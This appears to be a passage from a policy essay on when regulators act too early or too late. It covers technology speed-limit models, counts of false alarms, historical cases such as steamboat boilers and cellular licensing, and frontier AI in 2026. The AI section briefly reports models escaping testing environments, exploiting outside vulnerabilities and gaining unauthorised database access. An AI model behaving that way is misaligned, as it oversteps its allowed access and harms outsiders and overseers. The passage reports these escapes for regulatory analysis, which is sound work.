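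*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology in both ways, as the technology scales up and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) covered only learning by scaling up. In the newer model, the firm decides in each period how far to scale the technology and can never scale it back. It gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or how it learns, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

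Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps a technology's scale for each period based on the latest evidence. For instance, it might allow 10,000 users in the first year and 100,000 in the second if no serious problem has appeared.

The regulator sets the cap at the pace at which it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm can't go faster than the cap, but it may go slower if it learns something worrying that the regulator doesn't know. Since the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, anything that makes slowing down worthwhile for the firm makes it at least as worthwhile for society. On average, the outcome is therefore at least as good as if the regulator had been in charge. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if there is a finite number of possible scales, this is the only policy with that guarantee that never gives the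 regulator a reason to change course partway through.

The proof supports a form of policy but doesn't determine how high the cap should be. To set it, the regulator still has to estimate the chance of danger, the harm and the benefits, as in the two-period model. A policy with the best worst case may also do worse on average than one designed for a firm whose motives and knowledge the regulator understands.

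Slower scaling can also give people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology may become safe over time but is less likely to do so at larger scales. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers the case where nobody knows how productive safety research will be. In that case, a government that sets a maximum risk can't be sure when development will be allowed to continue, and one that sets a date can't be sure how high the risk will be by then.

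Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence that a pause would have been a mistake. If each early rule has a 20% chance of being needed, about four out of five will turn out to have been unnecessary, even if the regulator was right to adopt them all.

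### What the models leave out

All four models have a single regulator, but countries affect one another. If half of the harm in the two-period model would still arrive from abroad, a national rule costing 10 would prevent expected harm of only 6 over both periods, and the country would do better with no rule. Gans notes that countries can also learn from each other's experience, so too little learning tends to take place because each has a reason to let others take the risk. Companies also respond to rules. In a model outlined in ProMarket, a government decides whether to regulate AI, companies choose whether to comply or evade, and the government then decides how to respond.

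People disagree about how much competition should speed up a country's decisions. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest between the United States and China is not really a race and not worth running. If they are right, a country loses less by regulating first than its government may fear.

The models also assume that the regulator cares only about society's total costs and benefits. Real officials may worry more about blame for a visible accident than about products that never appear, or may want to please the industry they oversee. Guerreiro and colleagues mention the risk that dominant firms will shape the rules to suit themselves. In the two-period model k is fixed, but in practice a company can raise it by growing quickly, making customers dependent on its product and lobbying. Wansley proposes temporary moratoria partly to prevent this.

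A cap on scale also requires a way to measure it, and the four models use different measures. Acemoglu and Lensman count the share of sectors that use the technology, and Guerreiro and colleagues count users. Gans uses a general rate of adoption, which could mean how much the technology is used or in how many ways, while Koh and Sanguanmoo use an abstract level of development or deployment. The number of patients or miles is a fair measure of scale for a medicine or a driverless taxi, but a poor one for a technology that could do great harm in the hands of a few people or inside the company that makes it. A cap on computing power would cover some of those cases, but a firm that learned to get more from the same computers could make its product more dangerous without reaching the cap.

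## How often regulators misjudged the timing

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often regulators have acted too early or too late, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a mistake. A rule that proves unnecessary was not always a mistake, because officials can be right to act on a small chance of severe harm. It is fair to judge their timing by what the evidence supported when they decided.

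A rule can also be well timed and later go out of date. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) points out that every regulatory programme assumes a certain kind of business. A fire-safety rule written for a 500-room hotel, whose staff can let an inspector in, fits badly when someone rents out a spare bedroom through Airbnb for ten days a year.

Other apparent misjudgements were political decisions. In 2024 Congress extended the moratorium on passenger-safety rules for spaceflight, although the FAA had told it the year before that the industry was ready. In 1832 a bill to require federal inspection of steamboats failed in Congress, although boiler explosions were well known. Opponents of such laws appealed to property rights. Better evidence would probably have changed little in either case. The European Environment Agency, which has studied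 many late responses to hazards, identified a lack of political will as an especially important factor.

### Counting late warnings and false alarms

The closest thing to a count comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two volumes of case studies on hazards to health and the environment (the first appeared in 2001). Its closing chapter, *More or less precaution?*, reports that only five of the 34 case studies in the two volumes describe precautionary action, such as the European ban on hormones in cattle feed. Long delays were common in the rest. Senior American health scientists warned about leaded petrol in 1925, for example, but the industry kept a virtual monopoly on research into it until the 1970s.

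Governments acted quickly on the drug DES, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. Four to seven cases of a very rare cancer, or of reduced sperm counts for DBCP, were enough to prompt regulation. Governments took more than 40 years to act on smoking and lung cancer, probably in part because extra cases of a common disease are harder to notice than a few cases of a very rare one. The age of the technology and the stability of its design made little difference in these cases.

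The editors chose these cases for lessons about missed warnings, with help from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and an academy of environmental health scientists, so five timely actions out of 34 is not a success rate. Some of the other 29 cases are not clearly failures either, since they deal with open questions such as nanotechnology and radiation from mobile phones.

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for cases where precautionary action had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. To try to fill this gap in the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching publications and websites and interviewing experts from universities, industry and campaign groups. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

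A case counted as a real false alarm if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning a probability of at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national ones, then on journal articles. The table counts the verdicts they list.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
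|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Radiation from mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The suspected link between the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| A real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

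The other three genuine false alarms were a US swine flu vaccination campaign, restrictions on irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned as severely as before.

Four cases out of 88 is less than 5%, but the total would rise to 36, or 41%, if governments had acted on all 32 uncertain cases and all proved harmless. Many may stay uncertain for a long time because it is hard to prove that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

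The definition also leaves out rules that are far too strict for a small but real risk. Critics of precaution object to these as well as to rules against imaginary dangers. Hansen and Tickner reply that whether a rule is excessive is highly subjective. That is a fair reason not to count such rules, but the count then can't show that they are rare.

The review first appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued that the reviewers had called many highly uncertain risks "real". He said they had, for instance, treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and assumed that the feared danger from dioxin was real because children might swallow contaminated soil. Criteria like these could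 hide false alarms. The 2013 chapter still reported four false alarms.

Cox's objection weakens the claim that false alarms are rare, but it gives much less support to the critics' lists of false alarms, which wrongly included damage to the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. Regulators shouldn't take such lists as evidence that early action usually goes wrong.

### Why there is no overall error rate

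The four false alarms and the agency's 29 or so late responses don't show that regulators are usually late, because the two counts come from different searches and nobody knows what share of the mistakes each search found. Suppose the critics' lists included one in fifty early mistakes, while the agency's editors, who were looking for late ones, found one in five. There would then be 200 early mistakes and 145 late ones, and regulators would have been early more often than late.

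Calculating an error rate also requires a count of all the decisions regulators made, but case studies rarely cover well-timed rules that worked or committees that rightly did nothing.

Even for a single decision, nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. If a government bans a product, nobody finds out how much harm or good it would have done. Both searches also looked only at hazards. Hansen and Tickner's list includes mobile phones because of fears about brain cancer, but their method would have missed the decade in which American officials kept the phones off the market for reasons unrelated to health.

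Individual cases are therefore more useful than the totals, since they at least show what the regulator was looking at.

### Steamboat boilers

The first federal safety regulation in the United States dealt with exploding boilers. An explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824 and led to a bill that died in Congress. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws covered only travel within each state and were almost useless. In 1830 about 60 people died when the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis. The federal government then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. Historians consider this the first federal research grant.

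Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's researchers ran careful experiments, including blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved the popular belief that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. They also found that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and few people working on the rivers knew about it.

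After the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people, Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required each boiler to be inspected every six months. The inspector had to state whether the boiler was "sound and fit for use", but the law set no maximum pressure, testing method or construction standard. The boat's owner paid the inspector five dollars each time. Owners also had to employ a "competent number" of skilled engineers, though nobody tested the engineers. The strongest provision applied after an accident, when courts would presume negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise.

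A much stricter law followed in August 1852. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* lists standards for boiler construction, rules on safety valves and operating pressures, and licences for operators of passenger steamers. According to *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992), nine supervising inspectors oversaw the new system, and a passenger steamer could not get its papers until it complied.

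*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines records of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far people travelled. The table groups the paper's yearly figures into periods before and after each law. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions per year | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
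|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–37 | 9 | 87 | 23 | 220 |
| 1839–43 | 8 | 63 | 10 | 81 |
| 1847–51 | 14 | 163 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 6 | 46 | 2 | 19 |
| 1858–60 | 6 | 115 | 2 | 42 |

Between the mid-1830s and the years around 1850, yearly deaths almost doubled while the risk per mile travelled fell by half. Newspapers and members of Congress saw the deaths but couldn't have known that the risk was falling, because nobody had the mileage figures until economic historians reconstructed them in the 1970s. For a regulator, a falling rate suggests that the industry is learning, but a rising death toll makes an effective rule more valuable.

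Langlois and colleagues conclude that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, that the 1838 law did not, and that boilers had been getting safer all along. Their figures fit the first conclusion well but the other two less clearly, because explosions per mile barely fell between 1833 and 1838 and then more than halved. The 1838 law may have contributed to that later drop, perhaps through the presumption of negligence. The timing could also be a coincidence, since the design of the standard western steamboat engine was being settled at about the same time.

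Whether the 1852 law came late depends on what Congress could have required sooner. The main facts about explosions were available by 1836 and the design had settled by about 1840, so Congress could have set standards for pressure and construction a decade earlier. But some remedies were newer. Many explosions happened at the dock, where the pump that fed water to the boiler stopped along with the engine, so the water ran low while the fire kept burning. Separate pumps that kept working at the dock became common only in the years just before 1852, and reliable glass water gauges arrived around 1850. A law that required this equipment in 1838 might have failed, as the American truck brake rule did in 1975.

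Under the 1852 law, the Treasury Department also introduced a device that was not yet mature, the Evans safety guard. Working engineers resisted it, and Bernhardt considers it a failure (*The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, 2008). The law's basic boiler standards were overdue, while this device came too early, so a regulator has to judge the timing of each requirement separately.

### Cellular telephones

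The steamboat laws left passengers with too little protection. With cellular telephones, the American public had to wait for a product that worked, because nobody could offer the service without a licence to use radio frequencies. Cellular telephones were in effect banned until the FCC made a decision.

*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) dates the readiness of cellular telephone technology to the early 1970s. The FCC had begun looking for suitable frequencies in 1968. AT&T, whose laboratories had invented the system, argued for a single operator in each city because one network would use the frequencies more efficiently, while its potential competitors wanted AT&T excluded. The FCC changed its mind before settling on two operators per city in the early 1980s. It then held hearings to compare applicants for the second licence. When these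 led to protracted legal disputes, it switched to lotteries for smaller places. Service started in Chicago in late 1983, by which time Japan and Scandinavia already had it. Hausman puts the delay at seven to ten years.

He valued the loss by estimating how much more people would have been willing to pay for the service than they actually paid. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, this gain is a triangle with an area of:

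consumer gain = spending / (2 × elasticity)

The elasticity is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. Hausman estimated it at 0.51 from prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest metropolitan areas. Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on cellular service, so the formula gives a gain of roughly $24 billion a year. Hausman's estimate was about $50 billion with a curved demand line, which allows for a few people who would pay very high prices. That estimate is harder to defend because, at this elasticity, the total is infinite unless the calculation stops at some price, and even then the standard error was $23 billion.

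Hausman then estimated what Americans lost in 1983 alone, assuming that an earlier start would have given them ten years to take up the service. At 1994 demand and prices, the loss was $49.8 billion. It fell to $33.5 billion if the price was 50% higher, and to $16.7 billion if demand was also half as large. He put the cost of the whole delay at close to $100 billion. An earlier study he cites put it at about $85 billion.

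Two economists criticised these figures in comments published with the paper. Gregory Rosston, who worked at the FCC, pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so a price only 50% above the 1994 level was probably far too low for the earlier period. He added that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given the frequencies to a single operator. The delay may therefore have replaced a monopoly with competition between two companies. Ariel Pakes thought Hausman's method had serious problems but found the lower estimates believable, and large enough to justify examining the FCC closely.

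Of these points, the handset price weakens Hausman's estimate the most. Few people would have paid $2,600 for a telephone, so demand in 1983 could easily have been a small fraction of what he assumed. The delay, caused by a dispute over who should hold the licences, probably cost well below $100 billion, though even a tenth of that would be a large loss.

Nobody doubted that the technology worked, but the FCC did not have a good idea of how much consumers were losing from the delay. Around the time of its break-up in the early 1980s, AT&T predicted about one million subscribers by 1999, and there were 42 million by the end of 1996. Hausman argues that the FCC did not appear to consider consumers' losses at all. Even if it had, a forecast of one million subscribers might have made those losses look too small to change its decision.

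The FCC also held back voicemail. In 1981 it refused to let AT&T provide the service through its ordinary telephone exchanges, because it feared AT&T would subsidise voicemail with income from telephone customers. The FCC expected other companies to serve households and small businesses, but none did. It began approving the service in 1988, after AT&T's break-up, and the local telephone companies introduced it in 1990. Hausman estimates voicemail was worth about $1.3 billion a year to consumers by 1994. The worry about subsidies had some merit, but he found no sign that the FCC had compared the possible harm with the value of the service.

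### Swine flu and irradiated food

Two of the four real false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found developed very differently. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The outbreak fitted several theories of the time. Some scientists believed that major epidemics came every eleven years, which made one due in 1977, and others believed that dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy years. New strains had also tended to appear at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next.

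An official memorandum set out four options, from doing nothing to a full government vaccination programme. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the evidence of a pandemic was clearer. Officials discussed this only during a break in the meeting, and rejected it because distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. A small British trial soon found only mild symptoms in people infected with the virus, but the programme continued.

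About 40 million people had received the swine flu vaccine by December 1976, when officials suspended the programme over reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It appeared in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The expected pandemic did not occur. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong on the evidence available in March 1976. That seems right about making the vaccine, but less convincing about giving it to everyone before a second outbreak had appeared anywhere.

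The mistake with irradiated food lasted much longer. Radiation kills insects and bacteria in food and slows ripening. In 1963 the FDA allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon. It withdrew the permission for bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Hansen and Tickner consider the withdrawal reasonable because better studies were seriously needed. The FDA then approved no new uses until 1983, when it allowed irradiated spices.

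The poor quality of the research partly explains the delay. When the FDA reviewed more than 400 toxicity studies available by 1982, it found only five that met modern standards and could support a finding of safety on their own. Food additives are usually tested by feeding animals very large doses, but this method failed because the animals refused to eat heavily irradiated food. The World Health Organization had concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe to eat.

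Consumers lost little from the restriction on irradiated food, because better hygiene could achieve much the same result and many people did not want such food anyway. The same restriction on a product without good substitutes would have harmed consumers much more.

### Comparing the cases

The table adds cases from earlier sections. "Years to correction" is the time from the decision, or from the first clear warning or opportunity to act, until the government changed course.

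| Case | What the decision relied on | Error | Years to correction | Could the effects be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination | A small outbreak and theories about flu cycles | Too early | Under 1 | Not for people harmed by the vaccine |
| Truck brakes | Antilock devices in cars and aircraft | Too early | 3 to suspend the rule, 20 to replace it | Not for anyone hurt in a crash |
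| Car exhaust limits | The prospect of rapid improvement | Deadline too early | 3 | Mostly |
| California's electric car mandate | Hopes for better batteries | Too early | 6 | Mostly, though some firms had invested |
| Irradiated food | Animal studies, many of poor quality | Too strict for too long | 15 | Mostly |
| New low-risk medical devices | Resemblance to older devices | Too strict | 21 for a partial fix, 36 for a direct route | Only for later devices |
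| Voicemail | Fear of unfair subsidies | Permission too late | 7 | Not the lost years of use |
| Cellular telephones | An argument over who should hold licences | Permission too late | 7 to 10 | Not the lost years of use |
| Steamboat boilers | Notorious explosions | First law too weak, second late | 14 | No |
| Leaded petrol | Research controlled by the industry | Too late | 49 for a partial fix | No |
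| Passenger spaceflight | Fixed dates, then vague indicators | Possibly too late | 22 so far | Not yet known |

Some of these figures depend on the dates chosen. The steamboat delay is 14 years if counted from the first law but 28 if counted from the first bill. The leaded petrol figure ends with the 1974 requirement for unleaded petrol that protected catalytic converters. All eleven cases are well known or well documented, so they are a poor sample of regulation in general.

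The clearest difference is between rules that made people do something and decisions that kept a product off the market. Governments changed course on the first four cases in the table within six years. The four decisions that blocked a product lasted at least seven years, and two of them lasted fifteen or more. A likely reason is that people can see a demanding rule fail, as when warning lights flash on new trucks or carmakers show that they can't meet a quota. A blocked product has no customers to complain and no record of use that could show the officials were wrong. Experience abroad can supply some of this evidence, and Hausman thinks the FCC would have taken even longer over cellular telephones if other countries had not gone first.

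The 1838 steamboat law is an exception. It required inspections, but dozens of explosions in the years around 1850 made its failure public, and Congress still took 14 years to replace it. Weak rules may last longer than rules that are impossible to meet because companies can tolerate them. Carmakers and truck owners had the money, lawyers and motive to fight unworkable rules, while steamboat passengers were strangers to one another and different people on each trip. This doesn't explain every case, since AT&T had plenty of lawyers and still waited years for permission to offer voicemail.

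Hansen and Tickner suggest that unnecessary regulation does less lasting damage than missed warnings, partly because people can notice the mistake quickly. That holds for swine flu but not for irradiated food, which is also on their list. It holds even less for the medical devices, where the obstacle to harmless new products lasted two decades.

The evidence that built-in reviews lead to faster correction is weak. California's electric car mandate and the exhaust law both included reviews, and both governments adjusted their deadlines within six years. But without any scheduled review, a court suspended the truck brake rule within three years and health officials stopped the swine flu programme within months. Congress has also extended the spaceflight moratorium each time it was due to expire. A review date seems to help when someone has to present new evidence and the decision-maker has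 a reason to act on it.

Correcting a premature rule quickly can also cause a new delay. American companies lost much of their reason to develop antilock brakes after the court's ruling, and much of their reason to develop electric cars after California's retreat. In both cases the regulator might have done better to keep a smaller requirement, such as a trial fleet, while the technology improved.

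## What the traditional signals show for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the traditional signals suggest that the technology is still unsettled in late 2026, although more than a billion people use AI. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users at the start of the year.

### A category added during negotiations

The European Union had to change the categories of its AI Act while still negotiating the law. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by the risks of their intended use. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the original approach covered only AI with a limited number of purposes. It suited a program that screens job applicants, but had no obvious place for a model that can also write software and summarise medical records, because such a model has no single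 intended use.

*The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) traces the attempts to fix this. In 2022 France, then chairing the Council of the EU, proposed defining a "general purpose AI system" as one that its provider intends to perform generally applicable functions, such as translation or speech recognition. The Council, which represents national governments, included the definition in its negotiating position that December. The European Parliament's version instead covered systems adaptable to many applications they were not specifically designed for. It also added separate duties for foundation models, the large pretrained models that developers build other products on. According to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), Parliament confirmed its position in June 2023 and negotiators reached a provisional agreement that December.

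*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the agreed law as having a track for general-purpose AI parallel to the original risk classes. The law's definition of general-purpose AI, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), covers models capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how the provider sells them.

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* attributes the change to the surprising arrival of large language models in late 2022. That can't be the whole explanation, because France drafted its definition months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Some officials had evidently already noticed the gap. ChatGPT probably had more influence on how heavy the duties became.

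Over about two years, the regulatory test moved from what a provider intends, to what users can adapt a system to do, to what the model itself can do. A capability test should last longest because it doesn't depend on how a company describes its product, but it requires someone to measure capability.

AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, raise a different legal problem. The model inside an agent still fits the EU definition, but it is hard to decide where the system begins and ends. One company may supply the model, another the tools and a third the instructions, and an agent may start other agents as it works. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper estimate from the research group Epoch AI that nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. All of them might run on a few dozen models.

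The EU definition also leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exception looks more important than it did in 2023. In November 2026, the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A model that does this before its release can harm outsiders while still exempt from the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The recommendations he announced would require independent testing during training and development as well as after release.

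Neither the EU nor California approves frontier models one at a time, so there are no records like the FDA's De Novo records to show how often a new model fits no existing category. The evidence that AI's categories are unstable therefore comes from one law's history and from reasoning about agents.

### Whether AI has a dominant design

Bong Kangho, a researcher at South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute, applied the fluid, transitional and specific phases separately to four areas of the AI industry in *A Diagnosis of the AI Industry's Stage of Development and Its Implications* (2026, in Korean).

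| Area | Main evidence | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Most patents propose new models or uses, and few aim at cheaper production | Late fluid |
| Market | New firms keep entering, but money is concentrating in a few | Late fluid to early transitional |
| Product architecture | Developers have converged on transformers, but applications are diverging and formal standards are missing | Entering transitional |
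| Competition and revenue | Companies compete on features, and their revenue models are unstable | Late fluid to early transitional |
| Overall | A dominant architecture is close, but applications and infrastructure are unsettled | Entering transitional |

The evidence for convergence is strongest in architecture. Almost every major developer builds on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Bong argues that the most likely dominant design combines transformers, pretraining on very large amounts of data, and improvement through scale. Language models, image models, reasoning models and agents all build on this combination, much as saloons, trucks and SUVs all used the petrol engine.

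The business around this architecture is much less settled. More than 75% of venture capital deals in AI in 2025 were early-stage, and the shake-out that usually follows a dominant design, in which many firms fail and few enter, had not begun. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, or 91% of its estimated revenue. In early 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were spending two to three times what they earned. No international standards body had set a formal standard for the architecture of language models or for the interfaces that connect them to other software.

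Bong expects the transformer approach to become the dominant design within two or three years if computing becomes more efficient, formal standards appear, supplies of memory chips and power stabilise, and companies find reliable revenue models. Bong's diagnosis uses no numerical thresholds, so another analyst could reasonably place the industry half a phase earlier or later. Bong wrote it to guide South Korea's industrial strategy and did not consider whether anyone could write a good safety rule.

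An earlier assessment, *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem, 2023), put the industry firmly in the fluid phase. It combined theories from several fields and concluded that AI's dominant design would depend on business models as much as on technology. It also predicted that companies would sell AI mainly as a service. That prediction has held up well, since developers now sell access to most leading models over the internet. But Esade's *Who will win the AI race for market domination?*, a summary from the lead author's university, named Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Facebook, NVIDIA and Oracle as the companies leading the competition and did not mention OpenAI or Anthropic.

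*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) also found an open market. OpenAI seemed to be pulling ahead in 2023, but by late 2024 many models had caught up with its GPT-4 on a widely used test. Some of the paper's authors have advised technology companies on competition cases, though the test scores are public.

Individual products change much faster than the architecture. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. A typical frontier model lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from rivals. Companies withdrew their models after a median of 16 months. The transformer might well pass Anderson and Tushman's four-year test for a dominant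 design, but no model comes close to meeting it.

These figures exaggerate turnover in the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing one line of code. Large companies with tested systems probably switch more slowly. Turnover also depends on the use. A frontier model's share of programming work halved in about nine weeks and its share of role-play in seven months, while its share of translation did not decline. A regulator interested in translation may therefore be dealing with a fairly settled product, even though customers replace the same models quickly in other uses.

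For a regulator, convergence on transformers is less informative than convergence on the petrol engine was. The engine's design largely determined which hazards a car had and which parts a rule could cover. Transformers with nearly the same architecture can have very different capabilities, depending on their size, data and training. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes how hypothetical risks became documented within about a year, as models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. This happened without a new architecture. Even if the architecture settles by 2029, as Bong forecasts, the dangers may keep changing.

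### Falling prices

The best-known estimate of AI's falling cost comes from a study by Epoch AI. Roodman (2026) presents it in full in *The plunging price of thought*, and Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise it in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The study compares the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

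Other researchers have found much slower declines, largely because they measured different things.

| Source | What is priced | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | About three years to 2026 | 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a given score, using the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% |
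| Zhang and colleagues | AI services of a given quality | 2024 to 2026 | About 70% |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 40% |
| Zhu | List price per token of the same model over time | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) counted all the tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) that a model used on a test. The full count matters because newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers. The last row of the table shows the price trend without an adjustment for quality. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model much, and most of the decline in quality-adjusted prices comes from new models that offer more for a similar price.

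Zhu's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59% a year, partly because quality is hard to measure. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. Excluding them hardly changed the ranking of the models but made the estimated price decline much slower under two of the three methods. A regulator who relied on the same benchmarks to decide which models are dangerous would face this problem too.

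A fast decline can still be predictable, as solar power's was, but AI's prices are falling far faster. Farmer and Lafond found that faster declines tend to be more erratic. If that relationship held for a 13-fold annual decline, a typical yearly shock would put the price at about seven times the forecast or one-seventh of it. They fitted the relationship to technologies with much slower declines, so this figure is only a warning that forecasts could be far off.

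The data on AI show some of the same irregularity. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price had fallen 725-fold, compared with about 47-fold under the average trend. In Zhu's index, half of the total decline occurred in two months of 2025, and none occurred between January and July 2026.

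Forecasters could also use a pattern in how prices fall. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches that score, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

Whether the forecasts are good enough depends on the question. Suppose a harmful task costs $10,000 today and officials want to know who could afford it in two years. Prices fall 7-fold to 19-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, so the task would then cost between about $28 and $200, which almost anyone could pay. Officials could therefore plan for a capability to spread once it exists, even though they can't predict its price precisely or say when the next dangerous capability will appear.

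However, prices for real tasks may not follow those for benchmarks. Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen at all, partly because data on how many tokens each task takes were limited. Prices can also fall because investors are covering a company's losses, in which case some of the decline might reverse.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on a test rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are getting bigger and doing more reasoning. So at any moment only a few organisations may be able to afford the newest capabilities, while last year's are becoming cheap for everyone. Neither trend resembles the levelling-off that regulators have taken as a sign of maturity. These estimates also don't cover the cost of safety measures, which a regulator would need to know before requiring them.

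### Incidents without exposure

Two public databases are meant to count the harms AI causes. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors group the news stories about each event. The OECD's incident monitor searches the news automatically. Both depend on what journalists cover, so their counts would probably rise if newspapers wrote more about AI, even if AI had become no more harmful. Neither can include an incident that a company keeps to itself.

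Mandatory reporting should fill some of these gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state's emergency services office is due to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These reporting systems are too new to show a trend. If reports rise in 2027, there may be more incidents, or companies may have learned what to report, as with driverless cars in 2021.

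The "dozens" of escapes that the governor cited are a useful warning but little guide to how often escapes happen. Twenty-four escapes would mean that containment hardly works if there were a hundred tests, but that it nearly always works if there were ten million. Only the developers know how many tests they ran, for how long, and with what access to outside systems.

For public use, whether the incident rate rises or falls can depend on how exposure is measured. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter processed 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, a nearly 14,000-fold increase. If incidents on the platform had risen a thousandfold over the same period, the rate per token would have fallen by 93%. But an agent can use millions of tokens on one task, and the number of people using AI has grown far more slowly than token use. The rate per user could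 therefore have risen steeply while the rate per token fell.

Different harms probably need different measures. The number of users is a sensible measure for bad medical advice. For an agent that damages a company's files, a better measure would be the number of hours it works with permission to change files. For a model that helps someone build a weapon, a rate is of little use because one success could be a disaster.

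Regulators can act on repeated escapes from testing without knowing how often they happen, as they could with the driverless cars that blocked ambulances. The escapes show that some developers' containment has failed and that these failures can affect outsiders.

### Safety measures and the people who check them

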